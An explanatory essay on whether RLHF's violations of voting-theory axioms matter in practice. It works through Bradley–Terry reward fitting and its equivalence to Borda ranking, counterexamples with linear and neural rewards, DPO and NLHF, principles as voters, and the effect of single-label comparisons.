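# Do the voting-theory failures of RLHF matter in practice?

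## How preference training combines many people's judgments, and which voting conditions it breaks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. A developer shows people, called raters, two or more responses to the same prompt, records which one each rater prefers, and trains the model to produce responses of the kind they chose. The method relies on an asymmetry that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes, which is that people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

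Preference training produces a single model from the judgments of raters who disagree. Mathematicians have studied how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, in a field called social choice theory. They judge a voting rule by axioms, which are conditions that the rule must meet on every possible set of votes. Since about 2023, researchers have analysed preference training as a voting rule, with raters as the voters and responses as the candidates. They have proved that it breaks several axioms, including one that every standard voting rule meets. People who work on these methods disagree about how much that matters for real models.

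### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts from a reference policy, which is the language model as it stands before this training. A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The developer takes a prompt x, collects candidate responses, and asks raters to compare them. If raters rank more than two responses, the developer usually splits the ranking into pairs. Each entry in the resulting dataset contains the prompt, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

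The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives each prompt and response a single score. The standard way to fit it comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed in 1929 in a paper on tournament results. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores:

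P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points a 95% chance. Fitting consists of choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss doesn't include who made each comparison. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 40% the other, the formula treats the split as noise around a shared opinion, as if each rater had a 60% chance of choosing the first. It would give the same scores if 60% of raters firmly preferred the first response and 40% firmly preferred the second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information, such as the rater's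 identity, that affects the comparisons but isn't given to the reward model.

In the last step the developer trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the reference policy. For each prompt, training maximises

(average reward under π) − (1/β) · KL(π, π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If π could take any form at all, the best policy would be

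π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

To see why, call the distribution on the right q. A line of algebra turns the whole objective into −(1/β) · KL(π, q) plus a constant, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal. A larger β means stronger optimization, because it makes the penalty weaker and pushes more probability towards high-scoring responses. (Many papers use β for the penalty itself, so that a larger β there means weaker optimization.)

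### Five raters and three responses

Voting theory starts from a profile, the full record of which rater prefers which responses. Here is a small one for a single prompt, with five raters and responses A, B and C:

- three raters rank A first, then B, then C;
- two raters rank B first, then C, then A.

If three out of five raters prefer response A to both B and C, then A is the Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each other response. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it can occur even when each rater's own preferences are consistent.

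There are several ways to turn a profile into scores. The Copeland score of a response is the number of other responses that it beats by majority, which gives A two, B one and C zero. The Borda score also takes account of how large each majority is. In the version that students usually meet, which the chapter *Aggregation* in Stanford's online textbook on learning from human preferences sets out, each rater gives a response one point for every response ranked beneath it. With three responses that means two points for first place, one for second and none for last. The totals are:

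- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

A response gets one point each time a rater prefers it to a rival. With five raters and two rivals, each response can get at most ten points, so dividing its Borda score by ten gives the share of comparisons in which raters prefer it: 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

The debate over RLHF relies mostly on two axioms, which *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) states in a form that suits reward models. Pareto optimality, also called unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the resulting ranking places it higher. Every standard voting rule satisfies this. Pairwise majority consistency is stricter and requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the result must be that ranking. Only some standard voting rules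 meet this condition, and Borda's does not.

The voters in a profile can be written principles instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use principles that each rank responses by a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Pareto optimality then requires that a response get a higher reward than another if it is more helpful, more honest and more harmless, which is hard to object to.

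All five raters in the five-rater profile prefer B to C, so Pareto optimality requires B to rank above C. Majorities also prefer A to B and A to C. Together, these preferences form the ranking A, B, C, so pairwise majority consistency requires that ranking.

### Why training ranks responses by Borda score

Training produces a different ranking (B, A, C) because the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss put the responses in the order of their Borda scores. This theorem assumes that the developer knows, for every pair of responses to a prompt, what share of the population prefers each one. It also assumes that every pair carries equal weight in the loss and that each response can take any score, independently of the others.

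The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. The pair y and z contributes to the loss

−P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)),

and the derivative of this with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum, these derivatives sum to zero for each response y:

sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z ≠ y of P(y, z).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, apart from a constant factor. Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y. The term for y adds σ(0) = 1/2 to f(r(y)), so f(r(y)) equals the right-hand side plus 1/2. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

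The proof uses an equation that sets each competitor's predicted wins equal to its actual wins. This equation appears in Zermelo's 1929 paper, and several later authors rediscovered it. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, proved that the Borda and Zermelo rankings are equivalent when voters rank all the candidates. Siththaranjan and colleagues then brought this result to RLHF, where the raters' identities are the hidden context that the scores average over.

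For the five raters the equations have a definite solution. With A's score fixed at 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. Putting the probabilities that these scores imply beside the raters' real choices shows where the fit goes wrong:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

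The fitted model matches each response's total number of wins, but not the win rate in any pair. It ranks B above A, although three of the five raters prefer A. This happens because all five raters prefer B to C but only three prefer A to C, so B gains more from the comparison with C than it loses in the comparison with A. If C were removed, A would win three to two.

Halpern and colleagues say that a Borda ranking tends to favour widely acceptable responses, moving compromises that few people object to up the ranking and divisive responses down. B is such a compromise, since no rater puts it last, while two of the five put A last. A critic of Borda would call this a bias towards bland answers.

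With free scores and full data, training breaks pairwise majority consistency only where raters disagree in ways that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. When the model fits the raters, a majority prefers y to z exactly when y has the higher score, so the majority verdicts, the Borda scores and the learned scores all agree, and no cycle can form. The five raters do not fit the model. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at three to two and B beats C every time, A should also beat C every time. Among these raters, A beats C only at three to two.

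### What the theorem assumes

The theorem shows why Pareto optimality holds in the example. If every rater ranks y above z, each also ranks y above everything they rank below z. Each rater therefore gives y at least one more Borda point than z, and y gets the higher learned score. This argument requires that each response's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores must be a linear function of fixed features, training can rank z above y even when every rater prefers y.

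The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum. If all five raters had put A first, there would be no minimum, because the loss would keep falling as A's score rose. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, give the exact condition, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Lester Ford. If we draw an arrow from y to z whenever at least one rater prefers y to z, it must be possible to get from every response to every other by following the arrows. The five-rater profile meets this condition because its arrows run from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The condition is usually mild where several people judge each pair. In CoVal, a dataset of human preferences from OpenAI, 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles satisfy it. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding a small penalty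 on large scores, which guarantees a minimum and preserves the Borda order.

Assuming equal weight for all pairs is a more serious idealisation. If raters compared A with B far more often than they compared either with C, the A–B comparisons would dominate the fit and A would rank first. *Aggregation* warns that real pipelines may oversample long or controversial responses, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. The chapter also says that a wrong Bradley–Terry model breaks the link with Borda. That seems too strong, since the proof holds for any preference shares, including cyclic ones, provided that the loss weights all pairs equally. Developers can also change the voting rule, deliberately or by accident, when they prepare the labels. If they replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority choice, the same theorem yields the Copeland order.

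Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the policy π, using log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of the reward, where π₀ is the reference policy. Holliday and colleagues show that, if the policy can take any form, the optimum is again π₀ reweighted by Bradley–Terry scores, so the responses with the highest Borda scores gain most relative to π₀.

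Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), introduced by Munos and colleagues in 2024, looks for a policy that no other policy beats when raters compare a response from each, rather than giving each response a single score. Without a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, the resulting policy always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one (A in the five-rater example). If the majorities form a cycle instead, it spreads probability over several responses.

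### Three questions in one

Whether these failures matter in practice depends on whether violations occur with real raters' preferences, whether violations in the scores carry over to the policy, and whether anyone ends up worse off.

The theorems don't show how often these failures occur in practice. An axiom must hold for every possible profile of rater preferences, so one invented profile with five raters is enough to prove that training breaks pairwise majority consistency. Measuring how often real people's preferences look like that requires data in which several people have judged the same set of responses, because a majority verdict on a pair means little when only one person has seen it.

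Whether a violation reaches the policy depends on β and on the reference policy. In the five-rater example, if the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, the policy trained with β = 1 chooses B 51% of the time and A 38%. With β = 10, the same small gap in scores leads to 95% and 5%. If the reference policy instead gives A 60% and B and C 20% each, the policy trained with β = 1 still gives A 65% and B 29%. The majority's favourite, A, remains the most likely response even though the reward model ranks it second, and B overtakes it only when β passes about 3.6. The violation has some effect even at β = 1, since the odds of A against B fall from 3:1 to 2.2:1, but a user would hardly notice. An audit of the reward model alone therefore cannot show whether a violation reaches the policy. Halpern and colleagues make the broader point that a reward model can meet an axiom without producing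 a policy that does.

Harm is even harder to infer from comparisons, because they record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose the three raters in the majority value A at 6, B at 5 and C at 0, while the other two value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B is then worth 7 on average and A only 3.6, so overruling the majority was the right result. But the raters would make the same comparisons if the three valued A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, and the two valued B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A would then be worth 6 on average and B only 1.4, so overruling the majority would be a bad mistake.

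Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which training loses more than half of the available value, even though a majority always prefers the option with the higher average value. The best option is worth 6 on average and has a Borda score of 0.57. The next best is worth 2.8 but has a Borda score of 0.60, so training picks it instead.

They also describe a harm that occurs without breaking any majority condition. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most say they would rather see something other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This slightly benefits most users but severely harms the students who needed the grant to afford college. A majority vote on that choice would have produced the same result.

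Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank responses by their average value if the raters' disagreement amounts to the same kind of random variation around each response's average. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of content and varies with income. The researchers also prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can recover the order of average values in every case, however many comparisons it has.

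## The case that the failures are serious

Ge and colleagues proved that RLHF training can reverse a unanimous preference when shared parameters tie the scores together, and concluded that "the prevailing practice of RLHF is flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". Halpern and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. But they object that a unanimous preference is the strongest signal raters can give, and that a method that can ignore it fails a standard every ordinary voting rule meets.

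### Two blocs and six responses

Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of numerical features and let the reward be a weighted sum of them. With two features, a response at (2, 1) scores 2θ₁ + θ₂, and training chooses the weights θ₁ and θ₂. This corresponds to a reward model in which a pretrained language model computes the features from the prompt and response, and the developer trains only a final layer on top. Each rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, using their own weights. The raters submit complete rankings, which is far more data than developers collect, so missing data can't explain the failure.

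For every rater who prefers y to z, the training loss includes a penalty ℓ(r(z) − r(y)). Bradley–Terry training uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). The theorem covers any nonnegative ℓ that drops below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. For every such ℓ, there is a profile on which the best fit violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The hinge and exponential losses meet these conditions, so switching to one of them wouldn't rule out these failures.

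The proof builds that profile from three responses, a, b and c, and a slightly shifted copy of each. Two blocs of raters rank a, b and c in opposite orders, but everyone prefers c′, the copy of c, to c itself. Here is one instance, with two thirds of the raters in the majority bloc and scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss:

| Response | Features | Majority's rank | Minority's rank | Fitted score |
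|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |

The fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09. The six responses form 15 pairs, and the raters disagree about 14 of them. The fitted scores order all 14 as the majority does. The only pair in the wrong order is c′ and c, on which all the raters agree.

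A linear reward could have matched the majority's ranking exactly, since weights of 1 and 4 produce it, so this result violates pairwise majority consistency as well. (Ge and colleagues give the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put c′ below c. The slip doesn't affect the proof, because a larger second weight repairs it.)

### Why the fit gives up the unanimous pair

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example with only one rater. The rater's weights are (ε, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the rater values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0. If the reward's weights must have length 1 (θ₁² + θ₂² = 1), the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss are about 0.998 and 0.055. The scores are then 0.998 for a, 0 for b and −0.094 for c, so c ranks below b even though the only rater prefers c to b.

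The rater's own weights, scaled to length 1, would have put all three pairs in the right order. They lose because their total loss is higher:

| Comparison | Loss with the rater's own weights | Loss with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The loss depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction. Since a lies far from the other two responses, turning the weights towards the first feature widens two gaps considerably. Responses b and c are so close together that their gap stays small under any weights of length 1, so their loss stays near log 2, or 0.69. Ranking that pair correctly would reduce its loss only slightly and add a lot of loss on the other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the length limit to a budget. Comparisons in common directions, or between responses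 with very different features, have more influence over how training uses it.

A looser limit solves the problem in this example. Once the weights can be longer than about 4.3, the comparisons involving *a* add so little loss that the best fit ranks *c* above *b*.

Disagreement among raters has a similar effect to a length limit, even when the developer sets none. If two thirds of raters prefer y to z, the loss on that pair is lowest when y's reward is log 2 higher than z's, and a wider gap increases the loss. In the six-response example, the disputed pairs differ in both features, so together they keep both weights close to particular values. The unanimous pair pushes the weights away from those values, but it is only one of 15 pairs, and c′ is only about 0.11 from c, whereas responses that aren't copies of each other are at least 0.9 apart.

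The linear model was flexible enough to avoid the violation, because any single rater's weights respect every unanimous preference by definition. A suitable reward is therefore always available, but minimising the loss doesn't select it. This weakens the objection that an example with a single rater involves no aggregation and shows an ordinary error of fit, which a more flexible model would avoid, though that objection has some merit.

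Replacing the raters' individual choices with majority verdicts before training restores pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues proved that no method using only majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality when scores are linear. Their proof uses a response that beats eight others by majority but that no linear score can rank first. Some other response must therefore rank above it, and the majority verdicts don't show whether every rater considers that response worse.

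Ge and colleagues then give a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. A computer can do this efficiently, so the violations are avoidable even with linear rewards. This doesn't show that the rule would produce a better language model. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF methods.

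### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that replacing linear rewards with more flexible ones, polynomials of any fixed degree, does not remove the violations. Both axioms can still fail with only two features and three raters, under any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

In Hollender and Kraiczy's construction, two raters care only about one feature, say helpfulness, and a third cares only about another, say harmlessness. Across the responses in the data, each gain in helpfulness comes with a larger loss in harmlessness, except in one pair, where one response is slightly better on both. They position the responses so that the best-fitting reward is close to minus helpfulness minus harmlessness. This reward orders the disputed pairs as the majority wants, because the more helpful response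 in each pair loses more harmlessness than it gains in helpfulness. But in the remaining pair, it gives the lower score to the response that is better on both features.

The number of responses grows with the degree of the polynomial, from four for a linear reward to eight for a quadratic one and 112 for degree ten. A higher-degree polynomial might handle the data that a lower-degree one fails on, but it will fail on other data.

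Their result for neural networks is narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For any fixed width of two or more, Pareto optimality can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. The construction needs 27 responses at width two and about 1.5 billion at width 1,000. Smaller examples may exist, since the proof doesn't minimise the number of responses, but the result is far from showing that a large reward model fails on its actual data.

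Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, if the architecture is fixed and the parameters are suitably bounded. Even if this were proved, an important difference from practice would remain, because developers often train the whole network, including the layers that compute the features. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a special case that is convenient for analysis. Training the whole network can move c and c′ apart if enough comparisons require it, which would remove the cause of the failure in the examples above.

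The number of features matters too. With two features, a reward model can give three responses any score gaps as long as they don't lie on a line, and a model with thousands of features can usually fit any scores to the few responses to one prompt. The model is constrained because it must score the responses to all prompts with the same parameters. How often this reverses a preference in a large model is an empirical question. It also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that evenly spread comparisons of equal length restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards.

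### When optimization magnifies an error

Halpern and colleagues argue that policy training can magnify small errors in the reward. In the six-response example, the error puts c ahead of c′ by only 0.04. Training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the reference policy gives c and c′ equal probability, this lead makes c only 4% likelier than c′ at β = 1, but twice as likely when β is about 18.

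Magnification would do no harm for that profile, because c and c′ have the two lowest scores, and strong optimization makes both too rare for their order to matter. If the reference policy gives all six responses equal probability and β is 10, the trained policy produces either of them less than once in 10,000 responses.

But the same error can occur at the top of the ranking. If we reverse every rater's ranking and change the sign of every feature, the differences between preferred and rejected responses stay the same, so training produces the same weights. Every rater now prefers c to c′, and two thirds of them rank c first, but c′ has the highest score. With β = 1, the policy produces c and c′ about a quarter of the time each. With β = 10, it produces c′ 59% of the time and c 40%, and with β = 50, c′ 87% of the time. Here, strong optimization turns a small error in the reward into a policy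 that mostly produces a response every rater considers worse than c.

How much they lose is less clear. In the reversed profile, a majority rater with weights of 1 and 4 values c at 0, c′ at −0.1 and the next response at −4.9, so getting c′ instead of c would hardly bother that rater. The proof depends on near-copies, which in these examples are close in value as well as in features. The failure would be more worrying if two responses had almost the same features but differed in something vital, such as one digit in the dose of a medicine. Neither example includes such a case, although one is easy to imagine.

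Magnification is a stronger argument about majorities. In the five-rater profile, B scored 0.31 above A, a gap about eight times as large. This happened without any limit on the scores the reward model could assign, and A and B weren't near-copies.

### Principles as voters

Unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows. If each rater independently had a 90% chance of preferring the better of two responses, three raters would all prefer it 73% of the time, twenty raters 12% of the time, and a hundred almost never. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge this problem, and argue that Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are a few written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses using a written list of such principles, and developers train on its judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse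 Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that principles could be the voters, citing a precedent in the philosophy of science, where virtues such as simplicity can "vote" on theories.

The argument depends on the principles agreeing often, and there is some evidence against that. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) divides pairs of responses into three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, conflict if two principles favour different responses, and indifference if no principle favours either. For example, "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor" are in conflict because the first does better on helpfulness and the second does better on referring people to experts.

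Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to two datasets of human preferences about safety, using a language model to judge which response in each pair better followed each principle. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses their findings, a surprisingly large share of the pairs showed conflict or indifference.

This kind of consensus includes pairs where one principle favors an option and all the others are neutral, so strict unanimity must be even rarer. Adding principles may not help either. Buyl and colleagues point out that new principles can settle pairs on which the old ones were neutral, but are also likely to create more conflict.

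Another difficulty is that Constitutional AI doesn't normally collect a vote from each principle. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the language model receives a prompt, two responses and a set of principles, and gives a single probability that one response is better. It has already weighed the principles against one another before reward training begins. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorems describe a different procedure, in which each principle contributes its own comparisons to the loss. Developers could build such a system, and the theorems would apply more directly to it. Conitzer and colleagues sketch one that learns a separate rating for each principle and then combines the ratings.

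In the usual procedure, a reward model can go against all the principles because the labels it was trained on did. Buyl and colleagues define discretion arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs, those on which the principles agree, where a rater or a reward model chooses against the consensus. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* reports that annotators disagree even on such pairs, so some of them must be going against the principles. Before attributing a reward model's violation to aggregation, an auditor would have to rule out that the model learned it from the labels.

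### What an occasional violation says about a rule

Both of these arguments apply only if violations happen. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) describes a reason to worry even if they are rare. The paper studies positive involvement, an axiom which requires that adding a voter who ranks a winning candidate first must not make that candidate lose. Several well-known voting rules violate it. One reaction is that a violation is a serious problem if and only if it happens often enough. Another is to treat even a rare violation as evidence that the rule rests on a mistaken idea of who should win, which casts doubt on all of the rule's choices, including those that involve no violation.

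Hollender and Kraiczy's explanation somewhat supports this suspicion. In their examples, a comparison gains influence when the responses have very different features or when similar comparisons are frequent. Neither factor measures how much anyone cares about the outcome. Both affect the fitted weights even when they don't reverse a unanimous preference, so a reward model that passes an audit for Pareto optimality may still weigh people's preferences in a way nobody would choose.

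Violating pairwise majority consistency gives less reason to suspect that the principle behind RLHF is misconceived. When the reward model can give each response any score and all pairs get equal weight, training follows Borda's rule, which is an intelligible principle. Its supporters think it is good that broad support can outweigh a narrow majority, so the violation counts against the rule only if one already accepts the axiom.

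Holliday and colleagues apply the same two reactions to DPO and NLHF. They find that the voting rule corresponding to DPO can violate positive involvement, which Borda's rule never does, surprisingly given DPO's close link to Borda scores. They say that possible violations of such axioms "may increase our humility" about how well the methods align models with human preferences, even in cases where no violation occurs, but they don't conclude that either method is fundamentally misconceived. Without further evidence, this kind of argument can't support a much stronger conclusion.

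Even if only the frequency of failures matters, we still have to choose which frequency to measure. Holliday and Pacuit argue that a low violation rate across all profiles is a poor guide when choosing between two rules, because the rules often pick the same winner, in which case the choice makes no difference. They recommend measuring how often a rule violates an axiom among the profiles where the two rules disagree. In their simulations, which used 50,000 random profiles for each combination of numbers of voters and candidates, this conditional rate was much higher than the overall rate.

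Suppose that Bradley–Terry training and some alternative choose different responses on 2% of prompts, and that Bradley–Terry training violates an axiom on half of those prompts and no others. The overall violation rate is only 1%, but the rate is 50% among prompts where the choice of method affects the response. The same distinction applies to violation rates measured on real preference data. But if the two methods agree on 98% of prompts, most users would notice little difference between them. The 50% figure can therefore help a developer choose a method, but it doesn't show that the choice is important.

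Conitzer and colleagues make a broader complaint. Their position paper has twelve authors, including Holliday and Pacuit, and it calls reward modelling on data from diverse sources a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The worry about transparency doesn't depend on any particular axiom. They illustrate how much the choice of rule can matter with 23 voters:

- four rank the candidates A, B, C;
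- four rank them A, C, B;
- nine rank them B, C, A;
- four rank them C, A, B;
- two rank them C, B, A.

The Borda totals are 25 for C, 24 for B and 20 for A, so preference training would put C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. The majorities form a cycle, and a rule called ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B. Each candidate wins under a reasonable rule, so a developer who trains on these preferences has chosen C over the alternatives, probably without realising it.

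The example shows that the training loss can settle a contested question by default. It doesn't show that C is a bad choice, since the Borda totals of C and B are almost equal and someone could defend any of the three options. Conitzer and colleagues warn that such ad hoc methods of aggregation may produce systems that represent people badly or marginalise whole groups, although they don't present evidence that the aggregation rule has caused this.

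They propose asking a jury to rank the responses to each prompt, combining the rankings with an openly chosen voting rule, and training the reward model on the result. This would make the decision visible and let the developer choose a rule that satisfies the axioms that matter most. But the trained model might not satisfy those axioms, because a reward model would still have to learn the jury's collective rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy's one-rater example shows that a limited reward model can reverse a preference even when it learns from a single, consistent ranking.

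## The reply that each comparison has only one rater

The five-rater example assumes that the developer knows how all five people judge every pair of responses. Developers rarely have such data, because adding a second rater to each comparison would double the cost of labelling. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that this explains why RLHF works well despite breaking so many axioms. They prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair, reward modelling satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires the Condorcet winner, if there is one, to get the highest score.

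### Why one label per pair is enough

The assumption allows one person to label every pair, or different people to label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. With one label per pair, the share of raters who prefer y to z is either 0 or 1. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many other responses it beats, which is its Copeland score. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, and each of the others loses at least once, so the Condorcet winner has the highest score. If the labels form a ranking of n responses, the top one has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to zero, so the Copeland scores reproduce the ranking.

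The theorem about Borda scores almost completes the proof, but it requires the loss to have a minimum. With one label per pair, there is no minimum whenever a Condorcet winner exists, since that response never loses a comparison. Xiao and colleagues set the derivative of the loss to zero without dealing with this problem, but the small penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues use fixes it. Add (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, for some λ > 0, and write W_i for the number of wins of response i. At the minimum,

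W_i = sum over k ≠ i of σ(r_i − r_k) + λ · r_i.

The rest of the proof for Borda scores then works as before, with λ · t added to f(t), so a response with more wins has a higher score.

The order of the scores doesn't depend on λ, but the gaps between them do. Suppose the labels favour A over B, A over C, and B over C. With λ = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C are 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ = 0.001, they are 5.25, 0 and −5.25. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy chooses A 83% of the time in the first case and 99.5% in the second. How strongly the policy favours A therefore depends on a training setting and doesn't measure how many people prefer A.

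Stopping training early has a similar effect to the penalty. If all the scores start equal and change in small steps, a response with more wins immediately pulls ahead of one with fewer. It stays ahead because, if the two scores ever became equal, the loss would push the one with more wins up faster.

Xiao and colleagues point out that Pareto optimality can still fail. If the labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each response wins once, so all three get the same score, even though every label on A and B favours A. This is a weak objection to the method because, with one label per pair, every pair counts as unanimous, and no ranking could agree with all three labels.

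Having only one rater per comparison can cause a more serious problem for unanimity among the raters themselves. Suppose half the population ranks four responses y, z, v, w and the other half ranks them v, w, y, z. Everyone prefers y to z. If the developer picks a new rater at random for each pair, there is a one in sixteen chance that y loses to both v and w while z beats both. Then z has two wins and y only one, so z gets the higher score. If the developer had asked every rater about every pair, training with free scores would always have placed y above z. Using only one label per pair can therefore protect the majority conditions while causing violations of unanimity that fuller data would prevent.

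### The winner among the labels and the winner among the people

The theorem guarantees that the scores agree with the majority of the labels. With one label per pair, that majority may be very different from the majority of the population.

If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, then A is the Condorcet winner. But if the developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). The five-rater profile has these majorities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours in place of responses, to criticise RLHF.

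With one random rater for each pair, the five-rater profile can produce four sets of labels. Everyone prefers B to C, so only the other two labels vary:

| Winner of A against B | Winner of A against C | Chance | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 36% | A, B, C |
| A | C | 24% | three-way tie |
| B | A | 24% | B, A, C |
| B | C | 16% | B, C, A |

B, which has the higher Borda score, comes first 40% of the time, while A, the majority's favourite, comes first only 36% of the time. Even so, all four outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

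This happens because a response's expected number of wins is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each rival. That sum is its Borda score, up to a constant factor. Here the expected wins are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Labelling each pair once therefore replaces Borda's rule with a lottery, but the average win counts still rank the responses as Borda's rule would.

If one person labels all three pairs, the odds of coming first change to 60% for A and 40% for B, because the scores copy the ranking of whichever rater the developer happened to ask. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship. It never reverses a unanimous preference, but the majority's favourite still loses on two prompts in five.

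One label also isn't enough to tell a 60% majority from a unanimous one. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about estimating each label's reliability. If the true reliability is strictly between 0 and 1, one binary label is a single random draw, so recovering the reliability requires either repeated annotation or further structure in the data.

### Pooling labels across prompts

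Similarity between prompts can provide that structure. A reward model is useful only if it can score responses that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues note that it must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population. To do this, it has to apply what it learns from one comparison to similar ones.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar prompts, each with one response of type A, one of type B and one of type C, and one randomly chosen rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt. Each pair has only one label, so the assumption holds. Suppose also that the reward model gives all responses of the same type the same score, whatever the prompt. About 600 of the 1,000 labels on A and B favour A, about 600 of those on A and C favour A, and all 1,000 labels on B and C favour B. The loss is a sum over labels, so it is the same as if 1,000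 people had each labelled all the pairs for a single prompt. The scores that minimise the loss are again about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so B ranks first on every prompt.

A model that memorised each prompt separately would satisfy the theorem's conditions but learn nothing it could use on a new prompt.

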